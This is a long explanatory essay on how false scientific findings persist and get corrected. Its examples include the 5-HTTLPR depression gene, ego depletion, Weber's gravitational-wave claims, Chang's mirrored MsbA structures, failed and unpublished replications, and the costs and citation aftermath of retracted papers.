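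Now suppose ten groups try independently, and readers learn only that at least one succeeded. The probability of that is 1 − 0.4¹⁰ = 0.9999 if the foundation is true and 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 0.972 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 1.03, so readers have learned almost nothing about whether the foundation is true.

A stricter extension, which succeeds with probability only 0.05 if the foundation is false, is much more informative:

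| What readers learn | Probability that the foundation is true, ordinary extension | Probability that the foundation is true, strict extension |
|---|---|---|
| One group tried and succeeded | 67% | 92% |
| One group tried and failed | 36% | 30% |
| Ten groups tried and at least one succeeded | 51% | 71% |

Selective publication can mislead readers even more than this suggests, because they usually don't know how many groups tried. If the foundation is false, about three of ten ordinary extensions will succeed anyway. If only those three groups publish, a reader who assumes no other group tried will double the odds three times and conclude that the foundation is 89% likely to be true. Including the seven failures would lower the figure to 14%.

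### The serotonin transporter gene

Psychiatric geneticists built a literature like this around the serotonin transporter, a protein that returns the chemical messenger serotonin to nerve cells after they release it. The gene for this protein has a stretch of DNA, 5-HTTLPR, that comes in a short and a long version. Early reports linked the short version to depression, but attempts to replicate the link gave inconsistent results.

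Caspi, Sugden and colleagues (2003), in *Influence of life stress on depression*, proposed as an explanation that the short version matters only in people under stress. They studied 847 New Zealanders and counted stressful events, such as losing a job or a home, between the ages of 21 and 26. Among people with four or more such events, 33% of those with at least one short copy had an episode of depression in the past year, compared with 17% of those with two long copies. The second group had only 29 people, of whom about five were depressed. At the first group's rate, about ten would have been. Across the whole sample, the interaction between gene and stress was significant for symptoms of depression (p = 0.02) but narrowly missed significance for diagnosed depression (p = 0.056).

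By 2019 researchers had published about 450 studies of 5-HTTLPR, most of them positive, according to *5-HTTLPR* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. Some reported that the gene worked through the amygdala, a brain region, or through stress hormones. Others found that its effect depended on sex, parenting style or other genes, or linked it to insomnia and proneness to nostalgia. A meta-analysis of 15 studies concluded that it affected how well patients responded to antidepressants, and companies began selling genetic tests that included it, for up to $2,000 each. Slate Star Codex points out that researchers kept finding a role for the gene in whatever they already studied, which made them more confident in both the gene's importance and their existing ideas.

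Researchers should have taken the high rate of positive results as a warning. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* reviewed 315 papers on interactions between 34 genes and people's surroundings. Between 67% and 83% of the studies reported a significant interaction, and the rate did not seem to depend on which gene the researchers studied. Unless nearly all the genes mattered about equally, the studies were poor at showing which genes affect behavior.

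*No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (Border and colleagues, 2019) tested 18 popular depression genes in data on 621,214 people. It could test 5-HTTLPR only in a British part of the sample, where up to about 115,000 people had answered the relevant questions. Childhood abuse raised the odds of depression by about 66%, so the data were good enough to detect a known cause. But the effect of abuse hardly differed between people with different versions of 5-HTTLPR (the odds ratio for the interaction was 0.988, where 1 means no interaction; p = 0.919). As a set, the 18 genes were no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

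Earlier studies had been far too small. In a recent survey of the whole genome, the strongest genetic variant changed the odds of depression by only about 4%, and a study would need roughly 34,000 people to detect it reliably. The median sample in 103 earlier studies of genes and environment in psychiatry was 345 people. In those studies, 96% of the new findings were positive, but only 27% of the replication attempts were, and the attempts that found nothing had larger samples than those that succeeded.

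Supporters of the gene's role in depression replied that large studies measure stress and depression badly, often with short questionnaires. Border and colleagues tested this with simulations. Even if a coin toss had decided half the diagnoses and half the reports of trauma, they would almost certainly have detected an effect that a study of 1,000 people would have a 50% chance of finding. They also had to infer each person's version of 5-HTTLPR from nearby DNA, but they were right about 92% of the time or more, so errors are unlikely to have hidden an effect that large.

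Earlier reviews did not settle the question, partly because some pooled whatever researchers had published. *The serotonin theory of depression*, a review of reviews, lists a 2018 meta-analysis of 51 studies with 51,449 participants that found an interaction, with an odds ratio of 1.18. That same year, Culverhouse and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Collaborative meta-analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction*, using 31 data sets covering 38,802 people. They fixed the analysis in advance, ran identical code on every data set and included unpublished data. For childhood maltreatment and lifetime depression, the odds ratio was 1.05 (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.21).

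Culverhouse and colleagues also describe a criticism of two earlier meta-analyses that had reported strong evidence for the interaction. Critics said these meta-analyses combined p-values in a way that let studies with the opposite effect count as support. If so, an extension that contradicted the original finding could still make it look stronger.

Research on the idea has continued. *Time moderates the interplay between 5-HTTLPR and stress on depression risk*, a later meta-analysis of 22 studies and 27,383 people, reports an interaction for chronic stress (odds ratio 1.43) but none for acute stress (1.01). This narrower claim could be true, but Border and colleagues found no interaction with childhood abuse or living in a deprived area, both of which are often chronic. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression*, a 2026 review of studies on genes and exercise, describes large, repeatable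 interactions with a single common variant as statistically unlikely.

### Ego depletion

Psychologists had a similar experience with ego depletion, the claim that self-control runs down with use. In a typical experiment, half the participants first do a task that requires self-control, such as naming the ink color of a word that spells a different color. The other half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second self-control task. If the claim is right, the first group should do worse on it.

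Roy Baumeister and his colleagues introduced the idea of ego depletion in 1998. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* notes that hundreds of laboratory experiments have since tested it. A 2010 meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues combined 198 comparisons and found that the depleted and control groups differed by an average of 0.62 standard deviations (d = 0.62). With an effect that size, the average person in the depleted group would do worse than about 73% of the control group.

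Researchers were also debating what caused ego depletion before anyone had run a large test of whether it happened. A 2010 study of 60 people reported that it occurs only in those who believe willpower is limited. Psychologists took this as evidence against the idea that self-control uses up a resource. Carruth, Ramos and Miyake (2023), in *Does willpower mindset really moderate the ego-depletion effect?*, judged the statistical evidence shaky.

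The 2010 meta-analysis reported no test for publication bias. *Cognitive Reserve?* recounts that two other psychologists, Carter and McCullough, later obtained the data and found substantial evidence of it. They estimated what a perfectly precise study would find by looking at how the effect changed with the precision of the studies. In their estimate, the effect disappeared and even changed direction. Such corrections can overshoot, so the reversal did not show that using self-control improves it, but the result was a good reason to collect new data.

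Two large projects tested the ego-depletion effect with analyses planned in advance. In 2016, 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants found an effect of d = 0.04, which Radel, Gruet and Barzykowski describe as indistinguishable from zero in *Testing the ego-depletion effect in optimized conditions* (2019). In 2021, 36 laboratories with 3,531 participants found d = 0.06. At that size, the average depleted participant would do worse than about 52% of the other group, instead of the 73% implied by the earlier, larger estimate.

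An exploratory analysis of the 2021 data, including the participants the plan had excluded, gave a statistically significant effect of 0.08. A very small effect may therefore be real, but detecting it reliably would take an experiment with several thousand participants. Most of the earlier experiments were far smaller, so their positive results are weak evidence that it exists.

### Which assumption failed?

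When an extension does fail, the researchers still have to work out why. In 1906 the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To derive a prediction, a scientist combines the hypothesis with other assumptions, for instance that the instruments work and the samples are pure. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but the scientist cannot tell which by logic alone. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem.

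When a new experiment fails, it is often reasonable to blame the experiment rather than the finding it builds on. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure of a famous finding and 60% sure of a new technique, and the experiment will work if and only if both are sound. If the experiment fails, the probability that the finding is true drops only from 90% to 78%, while the probability that the technique works drops from 60% to 13%. Natelson was in roughly this position when he could not make polythiophene superconduct and looked for mistakes in his own samples.

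Several failures together are much stronger evidence than one. If five groups use five unrelated techniques, each with a 60% chance of working if the finding is true, and all five fail, the probability that the finding is true falls to about 8%. But someone has to know about all five failures to reach that figure, and a group that knows only about its own will still be 78% sure of the finding.

Scientists often have no reason to find out whether a result they couldn't use is wrong. An endocrinologist told Peterson and Panofsky that about half the findings his laboratory tried to use did not work well enough to pursue. He guessed that only 10% to 20% would prove irreproducible if the laboratory put all its effort into them. When a result looked especially useful, his group might try six or seven times, but if it still failed, they moved on without deciding that the original claim was wrong.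 This is a sensible way to run a laboratory, but other groups then have to discover for themselves that the result is hard to use.

Some of the scientists relied on word of mouth instead. They expected colleagues to hear which results were unreliable, stop citing them and eventually forget them. This may protect people with good connections, but others don't hear the warnings, as happened with Aβ*56.

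Researchers can argue about a test's assumptions for years, as they have with ego depletion. After the 2016 project, Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs, who had worked on the theory with him, objected that its first task did not deplete self-control. Vohs then led the 2021 project, which used two other procedures and also found almost no effect. *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) argues that this test doesn't count against the effect either.

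Defenders of ego depletion could be right that the tasks in the large tests were unsuitable, since nobody can measure self-control directly. But they should require proof that a task depletes self-control whether or not the experiment finds the effect. Many of the earlier positive experiments used similar tasks without such proof, so if the objection disqualifies the large tests, it also disqualifies much of the evidence that made people believe in ego depletion.

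### Why do conceptual replications rarely refute?

A conceptual replication tests the same idea by another method. If it succeeds, it can be better evidence than a direct replication, which may just reproduce an artifact. But if it fails, researchers can blame the new method.

Part of this asymmetry is legitimate. Suppose a difficult new test succeeds with probability 0.2 if the idea is true and 0.02 if it is false. If the idea is initially as likely to be true as false, a success raises its probability to 91%. A failure lowers it only to 45%, because most attempts would fail even if the idea were true.

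A successful test supports an idea only if a failed test would have counted against it. If failure is equally likely whether the idea is true or false, then so is success, because the probabilities of failure and success add up to 1. Researchers who say that a failed test would not have changed their minds should not become more confident when the test succeeds.

Researchers often decide what a study was testing after they see the result. If a new task produces ego depletion, they conclude that the effect is general. If it doesn't, they conclude that the task was a poor measure of self-control, and they may not publish the result. After years of this, the published record contains many studies that use different methods and all seem to support the effect.

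Supporters of the serotonin finding argued that exact repetition mattered less than agreement among surveys, brain scans, and studies of monkeys and genetically altered mice. That agreement would be strong evidence if each line of research could easily have produced evidence against the finding. But deleting the transporter gene in mice is a far larger change than the difference between the short and long human versions. The mouse results can show that the transporter affects how mice respond to stress even if the human variant has no detectable effect on depression.

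A failed direct replication is less ambiguous than a failed extension because it involves fewer new assumptions that could explain the failure, though researchers often ignore or explain away failed replications too.

### Where building is a good test

Building on a result tests it well when a small error in the result would cause an obvious failure, as is often the case in engineering. Satellite navigation, for example, depends on timing radio signals. According to relativity, clocks on the satellites should gain about 38 microseconds a day on clocks on the ground, and engineers correct for this. Radio signals travel about 300 meters in a microsecond, so if the predicted gain did not exist, the correction would introduce a distance error of more than 11 kilometers a day. The system almost certainly would not work as well as it does if the prediction were badly wrong, so a receiver that finds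 the right street is strong evidence for the prediction.

Some laboratory sciences come close to this. Structural biologists told Peterson and Panofsky that they can check a protein's inferred shape against its known sequence and chemistry, so an error should produce a visible conflict. Economists who download the same public data can recalculate one another's results. Conditions can differ within a single field. One materials scientist expected to get the same result as another laboratory if both had the same equipment, but another described claims that depended on a "magic batch" nobody could make again.

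Researchers who use precise equipment test only the properties their work depends on. An error in the OPERA detector's clock went unnoticed for more than three years while physicists used the detector to study how neutrinos change type. For that work, they mainly had to match each neutrino to a beam pulse, and the pulses lasted more than 100 times as long as the error. The error mattered only when they used the same clock to measure the neutrinos' speed.

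## What happens to replications that fail?

Even a failed direct replication often changes little. Many researchers never publish their failed replications, and when they do, critics may say they lacked the skill for the experiment or ran it in the wrong conditions. That defense of the original finding is sometimes correct, so both the finding and the replication need checking.

### How many failures go unpublished?

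In a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,576 scientists, more than 70% had tried and failed to reproduce another group's experiments, according to Scientific American's *Is There a Reproducibility Crisis in Science?* (2016). Editage's *Is the reproducibility crisis real?* reports that only 13% had published a failed replication, while 24% had published a successful one. So fewer than one in five of the scientists who had failed had ever published a failure. The share of individual failures that were published was probably even lower, since a scientist who failed five times and published one of those failures counts as having published.

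Cobey, Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues surveyed 1,630 biomedical researchers for *Biomedical researchers' perspectives on the reproducibility of research* (2024). They found that 47% had failed at least once to replicate another team's study, 10% had always succeeded and 43% had never tried. About half of those who had tried had published the result, and a quarter did not intend to. These publication figures include both successful and failed replications, so they don't show how many failures went unpublished.

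In the same survey, 47% of the researchers had failed to replicate someone else's work, but only 11% had ever heard from a person who could not reproduce theirs. The gap suggests that researchers often don't tell the original researchers about a failed replication, although some of the gap may arise because many laboratories try to repeat the same few famous papers. Only 7% of the people invited took part, and those who worry about reproducibility may have been more likely to answer.

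These failures often go unreported, partly because many of the attempts were never meant to be studies in their own right. *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors in the United States and India, found that many repeat an experiment before extending it. Among those who had tried to replicate others' work, only 34% in the United States and 15% in India reported success. The rest had failed or succeeded only in part. After a failure, such laboratories usually move on, as several did with Aβ\*56. Researchers also have little to gain from writing up a failure. Two-thirds of respondents to Cobey and colleagues' survey thought their institution valued new research over replication.

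Large replication projects give a better idea of how often results fail, because the organizers report every completed attempt. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, tested claims from 164 papers in 54 journals. About 49% of the papers replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and followed the original pattern. Another 40% showed no significant effect, and 10% showed a significant effect with a different pattern. The team could attempt only studies that were feasible to repeat, so the rate for the whole literature could be higher or lower.

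Researchers can also overlook published replications that failed. FORRT's *Making Replications Count*, a project that tracks replications, is building tools that display a paper's replications next to it in search results.

### When the failure is published

In 2010 researchers reported in *Science* that a bacterium from a California lake could use arsenic in place of phosphorus, which all known life needs. Two papers described failed replications in 2012, but *Science* did not retract the original until 2025. Retraction Watch's *After 15 years of controversy, Science retracts ‘arsenic life’ paper* (2025) reports the journal's explanation that in 2012 it reserved retractions for data manipulation and for problems that authors themselves reported. The journal now attributes the results to contamination. Horizons' *Dispute about retracting an article* (2026) reports that the original researchers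 protested the retraction and stand by their data.

A disagreement over a failed replication can last because the original researchers may question the replicators' competence, as Anversa's collaborator did after the 2004 heart studies. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that experiments alone sometimes cannot settle who is right. The main example in his 1985 book *Changing Order* is the search for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts.

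Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, hung up aluminum bars weighing more than a ton and fitted them with sensors for tiny vibrations. In 1969 he reported that bars in Maryland and near Chicago had vibrated at the same moments, as they should if a wave had passed through both. The waves would have been far stronger than physicists expected. By the mid-1970s several other groups had built detectors and found nothing convincing, but Weber could reply that their detectors were not good enough. Collins saw a circle in the argument:

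1. To find out whether strong gravitational waves reach Earth, physicists need a good detector.
2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if the waves are there and no signal if they aren't.
4. To know which result is right, physicists must already know whether the waves reach Earth.

He called this the experimenter's regress. It did not arise among the physicists he studied who were building a new type of laser, because everyone could see whether the laser worked. In Weber's case, he argued, physicists escaped the regress partly by relying on things other than the measurements, such as the experimenters' reputations and how well the claim fitted with the rest of physics.

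The philosopher Allan Franklin replied in 1994 that the physicists had good experimental reasons for rejecting Weber's claim. They could calibrate a detector by giving the bar a small push of known energy and checking whether the instruments recorded it. Weber's method of analyzing the data was worse at finding these artificial pulses than his critics' method. Weber answered that real waves might have a different shape, so some critics also analyzed their own data with his method and still found nothing.

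Weber had also made mistakes that anyone could check. He reported that his detector and another group's had responded at the same moments, but the two groups had recorded the time in different time zones. The signals he matched were about four hours apart, which showed that his method could find matches in noise.

Collins pointed out that a push tests the bar fairly only if it affects it as a gravitational wave would, which is another assumption. But physicists had much better grounds for this assumption than for believing in Weber's waves. Another philosopher, Sylvia Culp, added that researchers can escape the circle by using several techniques that rest on different assumptions. When physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, they had already tested their instruments with simulated signals. The waves were far too weak for Weber's bars to have picked up.

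The regress is therefore a real problem mainly where nobody can produce a known signal, as with ego depletion.

### Geoffrey Chang's protein structures

Biochemists faced a similar difficulty for five years after Geoffrey Chang, of the Scripps Research Institute in San Diego, published the structure of the bacterial protein MsbA in 2001. MsbA is an ABC transporter, one of a large family of proteins that move molecules across cell membranes. Some of them pump antibiotics out of bacteria or chemotherapy drugs out of cancer cells. Chang's structure was the first of a complete ABC transporter, according to *A Scientist's Nightmare* (2006), a news article in *Science*.

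Chang and his colleagues used X-ray crystallography. A crystal of the protein scatters an X-ray beam into a pattern of spots, from which a computer can work out a map of the protein's electrons. The brightness of the spots is not enough, because the computer also needs the phase of each scattered wave, meaning where its peaks and troughs fall. To find the phases, crystallographers can soak heavy atoms such as mercury into the crystal. These create a small difference between each spot and the one opposite it:

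Δ = |F(h, k, l)| − |F(−h, −k, −l)|

Here h, k and l identify the spot, and |F| is the strength of the scattered wave. Chang's group converted its measurements with a homemade program that swapped the two columns of data, which reversed the sign of every Δ.

A mistake like this still produces a readable map, because the calculation that locates the heavy atoms always has two solutions, which are mirror images of each other. Normally only the right solution gives a readable map, but reversing the signs in the data makes the wrong one give it instead. The resulting map is a mirror image of the real protein.

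Jeffrey (2009), *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, deliberately made the same sign error with data from two other proteins. The usual quality statistics were almost identical whether the signs were right or wrong. In a sharp map, a crystallographer would notice that the protein's coils turned the wrong way. Chang's first map had a resolution of only 4.5 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter), which made the direction very hard to see.

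The model's poor fit to the data was still a warning sign. The group blamed disorder in the crystal and allowed for it by fitting 16 copies of the model at once. The mismatch with data held back from the fitting fell by 7 percentage points, but Jeffrey considers the use of 16 copies overfitting, in which a model with too much freedom matches data it doesn't explain. The group also left out the weakest measurements, which made the fit look better.

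By 2005 Chang's laboratory had published five papers on MsbA and another transporter, EmrE, all with the same error. Each new structure was based on its own measurements, so the papers seemed to support one another. Jeffrey thinks the earlier structures influenced how the group interpreted the later maps.

Other researchers had doubts from the start. In Stephan's *A Tale of Two Transporters*, Kaspar Locher of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology, who had worked on the structure of a related transporter, said that Chang's MsbA structure had come as a surprise. The two structures did not agree. Biochemical experiments also pointed to a different arrangement. Gawrylewski's *Retractions unsettle structural bio* quotes Christopher Higgins of Imperial College London as saying that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why".

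Researchers whose results contradicted the structure had trouble getting them accepted. David Clarke of the University of Toronto told *Science* that his team had struggled to persuade journals to take such biochemical studies. He had also served on grant panels, where he said applicants with such results "were given a rough time" (quoted in the blog post *A Sign, a Flipped Structure, and a Scientific Flameout of Epic Proportions*, 2007). Petsko wrote in *And the second shall be first* (2007) that a number of scientists had been unable to publish, and that he knew of at least one whose grant application had failed for this reason. These are a few people's recollections, and nobody has counted the papers and grants affected.

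In September 2006 Locher and Roger Dawson published a much clearer structure of a related transporter. It fitted the biochemical evidence but conflicted with Chang's structure. Chang then found the swapped columns, and that December *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the three papers in *Science*. Retractions of the other two, in different journals, followed in 2007. Gawrylewski reports that other papers had cited the five 729 times by the time of the first retractions. Colleagues accepted that the error was honest, and many praised Chang for acting quickly.

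Petsko concluded that the only reliable test of a protein structure is whether it fits what researchers already know about the protein. That test would have raised doubts about Chang's structure in 2001. But reviewers who resisted Clarke's results may have thought they were applying the same test, with Chang's structure as the established knowledge. They would have done better to ask how many independent sources supported each side. The biochemical evidence came from several laboratories, whereas all the structures that contradicted it came from one group using one computer program.

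### Do replicators lack skill or context?

The claim that a replication failed because of its circumstances can be tested. Jay Van Bavel and colleagues tried to test it in 2016 on 100 psychology studies that an earlier project had repeated. Without knowing which studies had replicated, they rated how much each topic was likely to depend on time, place or culture. Studies on topics rated more context-dependent replicated less often, with a correlation of about −0.23.

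That relationship is weak, and context may not be the cause. Yoel Inbar pointed out the same year that social psychology has more context-dependent topics and a lower replication rate than cognitive psychology. When Inbar compared studies within each field, the relationship largely disappeared.

Many Labs 2, a 2018 project led by Richard Klein, measured the effect of context directly. Researchers repeated 28 psychology studies with about 15,000 people in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. Effects that were missing in one place rarely appeared in another, as they should have if context explained the failures. Fifteen of the 28 effects replicated overall, and the effects that varied most between samples were mainly large ones that had replicated. Only one effect that was close to zero overall varied significantly. Whether people took part in a laboratory or online also made very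 little difference.

But if a study's materials were badly chosen, they could have failed everywhere. Many Labs 5, led by Charles Ebersole and published in 2020, dealt with this objection. The team chose 10 replications whose designs the original authors had criticized before any data came in. They revised the designs, had experts review them, and then ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories:

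| Version of the 10 studies | Median effect (correlation) |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| First replications | 0.11 |
| Same replication design, repeated in several laboratories | 0.04 |
| Design revised after expert review | 0.05 |

In this small sample of ten studies, expert advice made almost no difference to the typical effect, though it may have helped in one or two.

These results seriously weaken the defense that context or poor design explains failed replications in psychology, at least for studies simple enough to send to many laboratories. They provide little evidence about experiments that require keeping cells alive or growing a crystal. In the survey by Cobey and colleagues, a third of biomedical researchers thought that the technical expertise a replication requires contributes to irreproducibility "very often" or "always", and only 12% thought it does not contribute.

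### A year spent on cell sorting

Mina Bissell, a cancer biologist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, warned in 2013 that replicators often lack the time and resources to master a difficult method. Her laboratory had recently been working on human breast cells with Kornelia Polyak's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, and for about a year the two laboratories could not get the same results.

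Both laboratories broke up breast tissue into single cells, attached fluorescent antibodies to proteins on the cells' surfaces, and put the cells through a sorting machine. The machine passes the cells through a laser beam one at a time and separates them by how brightly they glow in each color. Each type of cell should form its own cluster on a graph of the brightness, but the two laboratories' graphs looked different.

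The two teams checked the likely causes of their differing results, including their equipment and chemicals, but found no explanation. They found the cause only when a scientist from each laboratory processed the same tissue side by side. One laboratory stirred the tissue vigorously while enzymes broke it up, and the other rocked it gently for much longer. Hines and colleagues reported in 2014 that the results agreed once both laboratories treated the tissue in the same way.

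Neither laboratory was careless, and a written protocol might easily have left out such a detail. If the two had been rivals, one could have published a failed replication and the other could have blamed the first laboratory's technique, each with a reasonable case. It helped that they were working together and had no famous claim to defend.

### What would separate a false finding from a clumsy replication?

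A single failed replication is rarely enough to show that the original finding was wrong. Tyner and colleagues designed their replications to have a very high chance of detecting an effect of the original size, used the original materials where they could and had the plans reviewed in advance. They still caution that any one failure could be due to chance, an unnoticed difference from the original study or a mistake in carrying out the replication. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, reports that with typical sample sizes, one original study and one replication often don't contain enough information for a firm conclusion.

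More informative evidence comes from tests whose results should differ depending on which side is right:

| Test | Points to a false finding | Points to a faulty replication |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a known effect with the same method | The replicators find it, but not the disputed effect | They miss the known effect too |
| Have both laboratories test the same samples without knowing which is which | The original laboratory cannot tell them apart either | Only the original laboratory can |
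| Restore a condition that the original authors say was missing | The effect stays away | The effect returns |
| Repeat the study in many laboratories | Results cluster around zero | Some laboratories find the effect every time |

A failed replication can be much more informative if the laboratory has also passed a positive control, which is a test with a known effect. Suppose a finding has a 50% chance of being true. A skilled laboratory gets a positive result 90% of the time if the finding is true and 5% of the time if it is false. Three in ten laboratories lack the necessary skill and get a positive result 5% of the time whether or not the finding is true. After one failed replication, the finding still has a 27% chance of being true. If the laboratory has passed a control that only skilled laboratories pass, the chance drops to about 10%.

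When the original researchers blame a failed replication on a missing condition, they should name that condition before the next experiment. Anyone could check the seasonal explanation for Loewi's results, for example, by repeating the experiment a few months later. If the researchers suggest a new condition after every failure and the effect never returns, it becomes steadily less believable that a missing condition is to blame.

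The most convincing evidence is a cause that produces the disputed result when present and, when corrected, makes it disappear. Researchers found such a cause for MsbA, where the original work was at fault, and for the cell sorting dispute, where techniques differed. Finding one may require going back to the earliest records, because anyone who started from Chang's converted data would have reproduced his error.

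Recalculating a study's results is often difficult even when its authors share their files. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes attempts to do this for 64 recent psychology articles. The teams could fully reproduce 58% of the articles from the authors' final data sets. They could reproduce only 28% from the raw data, mostly because they could not reconstruct how the authors had cleaned the data and decided what to exclude.

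## What does it cost to undo a false foundation?

Even after scientists agree that a finding is false, usually nobody deals with the work that depended on it. Retracted papers account for a small part of research spending. Other scientists' wasted work, weaker medical evidence and errors left in the literature are probably much larger losses, but few people have tried to measure them.

### The money behind the papers

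In *Financial costs and personal consequences of research misconduct resulting in retracted publications* (2014), Stern, Casadevall and colleagues estimated how much NIH money went into papers that journals later retracted for misconduct. They traced NIH grants for 149 of 291 American articles published between 1992 and 2012. They divided each grant by the number of papers it had supported, then added up the shares for each retracted paper. The average was $392,582 per paper and the median $239,381. The total, adjusted for inflation, was about $58 million, or roughly 0.01% of the NIH budget over the period.

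Stern and colleagues also made deliberately high estimates. Counting the full value of every grant that supported any of the retracted papers gives $1.67 billion, still less than 1% of the NIH budget. If only 1% of misconduct is ever detected, the NIH may have spent about $12.4 billion on research involving misconduct. The team put that at 1.5% of the budget, but their figures imply 2% to 3%, depending on how one adjusts for inflation.

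The $58 million may be too high in one respect, since some of the money probably paid for usable research. But it leaves out honest errors, such as Chang's swapped columns, and the cost of investigations, which exceeded $500,000 in one case at a cancer institute.

The biggest omission is the money other scientists spent building on the false papers. Stern and colleagues say this might exceed the cost of the papers themselves, and for a foundational finding it almost certainly does. If a dozen laboratories each spend $100,000 trying to use a false result, their total is three times the cost of the average retracted paper. Nobody has a reliable total because it is hard to separate the wasted money from the rest, as with the NIH's spending on heart stem cells.

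### Who pays with their career?

Scientists whom the US government finds guilty of misconduct usually lose most of their research career. Stern and colleagues followed 35 of them and found that their median output fell by 92%. In a separate group of 44, more than half published nothing in the three years after they were found guilty.

Co-authors can suffer too, especially less well-known ones. *Does Science Self-Correct?*, an article in an online newsletter, describes a 2019 study by Jin, Jones, Lu and Uzzi of how a retraction affects citations to its co-authors' other work. The most eminent 10% of authors saw hardly any change, while the rest lost a significant number of citations. Part of this difference may be fair, because a junior scientist who ran the experiments is sometimes the one at fault. But senior authors such as Batlogg and Ashe are usually better placed to ask for the raw data.

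### Damage to sound research nearby

A retraction can also hurt scientists who had nothing to do with the false paper. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied 1,104 retracted biomedical papers and about 60,000 earlier papers on closely related subjects by other authors. After a retraction, citations to the related papers fell by about 6% compared with articles printed next to them in the same journal issues, and the gap kept growing.

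The size of the drop depended on why the journal had retracted the paper:

| State of the retracted results | Change in citations to related papers |
|---|---|
| Still valid (for example, a publisher's error) | No significant change |
| In doubt | −8.7% |
| Invalid | −6.2% |

New publications in the affected fields also declined, and NIH funding declined even more.

Scientists are right to leave a subject if a false paper made it look promising when it wasn't. But if that is why they leave, an honest mistake should drive them away about as much as fraud does, since both leave the result invalid. Azoulay and colleagues found that among papers with invalid results, citations to related work fell by 7.8% after clear deception and did not fall, on average, after honest mistakes. Scientists in companies, who have less reason to worry about academic reputation, hardly reduced their citations to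 related papers. This suggests that academics avoided the subject partly to protect their reputations, although they may also have suspected more fraud in related work.

In 2005, the South Korean scientist Woo-Suk Hwang claimed to have made stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Science* retracted the paper within a year, and South Korea cut its investment in stem cell research for five years. Other researchers avoided everything in the paper, including some lesser claims that pointed to a different way of making embryonic stem cells. A Harvard group showed in 2007 that those claims had been useful.

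### Do scientists stop citing a retracted paper?

On average, researchers cite a paper much less after it is retracted. Azoulay and colleagues found that retracted papers lost 69% of their citations relative to controls. Mohasel Arjomandi (*Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, 2026) found a similar drop of about 64% for 11,788 biomedical papers, from about 1.3 times as many citations as comparable papers before retraction to 0.47 times as many two years afterwards. Memon, West and O'Connor (*Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, 2025) found that highly cited papers lose proportionally more citations and that their retractions attract more attention.

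In 2019 four researchers reported concerns to journals about 172 papers by the Iranian nutrition researcher Zatollah Asemi. According to The Scientist's *Integrity Concerns Fail to Slow Citation of Problematic Papers*, the journals had since retracted 23 of them, published expressions of concern about 38, attached other notices to 41 and done nothing about 70. A study of Asemi's clinical trials found that the notices had almost no effect on citations, which rose and fell in much the same way whether or not a paper had one.

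The notices came five years after publication on average, around when citations peak and start to fall anyway. The papers without notices were also a poor control group, since readers who had heard about the concerns may have avoided all of Asemi's work. The study shows that late notices added little in this case, which doesn't contradict the larger studies. Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison also doubted that the result applies more widely.

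When scientists cite a retracted paper, they rarely mention the retraction. Mohasel Arjomandi cites an earlier study in which only 5.4% of the passages citing biomedical papers after retraction acknowledged it. In 2008, a journal retracted a 2005 trial of omega-3 fatty acids for a lung disease because the data were false. Lab Manager reports that 96% of the 112 later citations that Schneider's team could examine did not mention the retraction. Some authors were still citing the trial to support the treatment 11 years later.

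### What did people cite the visfatin paper for?

In 2005 Iichiro Shimomura's group at Osaka University reported in *Science* that body fat releases a hormone, visfatin, that acts like insulin, attaching to the insulin receptor and lowering blood sugar in mice. According to Chi, in *What is visfatin?*, the university demanded a retraction after an investigation, although Shimomura said there was no evidence of fraud. The group retracted the paper in 2007. As of July 2026, Retraction Watch counted 232 citations before the retraction and 1,351 after it.

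Much of this imbalance comes from timing. The paper was less than three years old when the authors retracted it, so most of its citations were still to come. The most-cited retracted paper, a 2002 study of adult stem cells, has the opposite pattern, with 4,492 citations before retraction and 35 after. *Nature* retracted it only in 2024, but two journalists had reported doubts about it in 2007, and about two-thirds of the citations came after that, according to Scientific American's *A Retracted Stem Cell Study Reveals Science’s Shortcomings*. A low count after retraction may therefore just mean that the journal acted too late.

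The visfatin paper was also partly right, since fat tissue does produce the protein. Scientists already knew it by other names, including Nampt, an enzyme that cells use to make the molecule NAD. *Nampt/PBEF/visfatin regulates insulin secretion in β cells* (Revollo, Körner and colleagues, 2007) confirmed that it works as an enzyme but found no insulin-like effect. Later authors can still cite the *Science* paper for the name, or for finding the protein in fat, without relying on anything false, but they need other evidence for the insulin-like effect.

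Review articles have treated the retracted visfatin paper differently. *Visfatin/Nampt*, from 2013, cites it as the first description of visfatin and explains that its authors retracted it because the effect on blood sugar could not be reproduced. *Adipose Tissue and Adipokines*, from 2014, also notes the retraction, but describes visfatin's action on the insulin receptor as if it were established. It then cites a meta-analysis linking visfatin levels to obesity and diabetes, although such a link doesn't show that visfatin acts like insulin.

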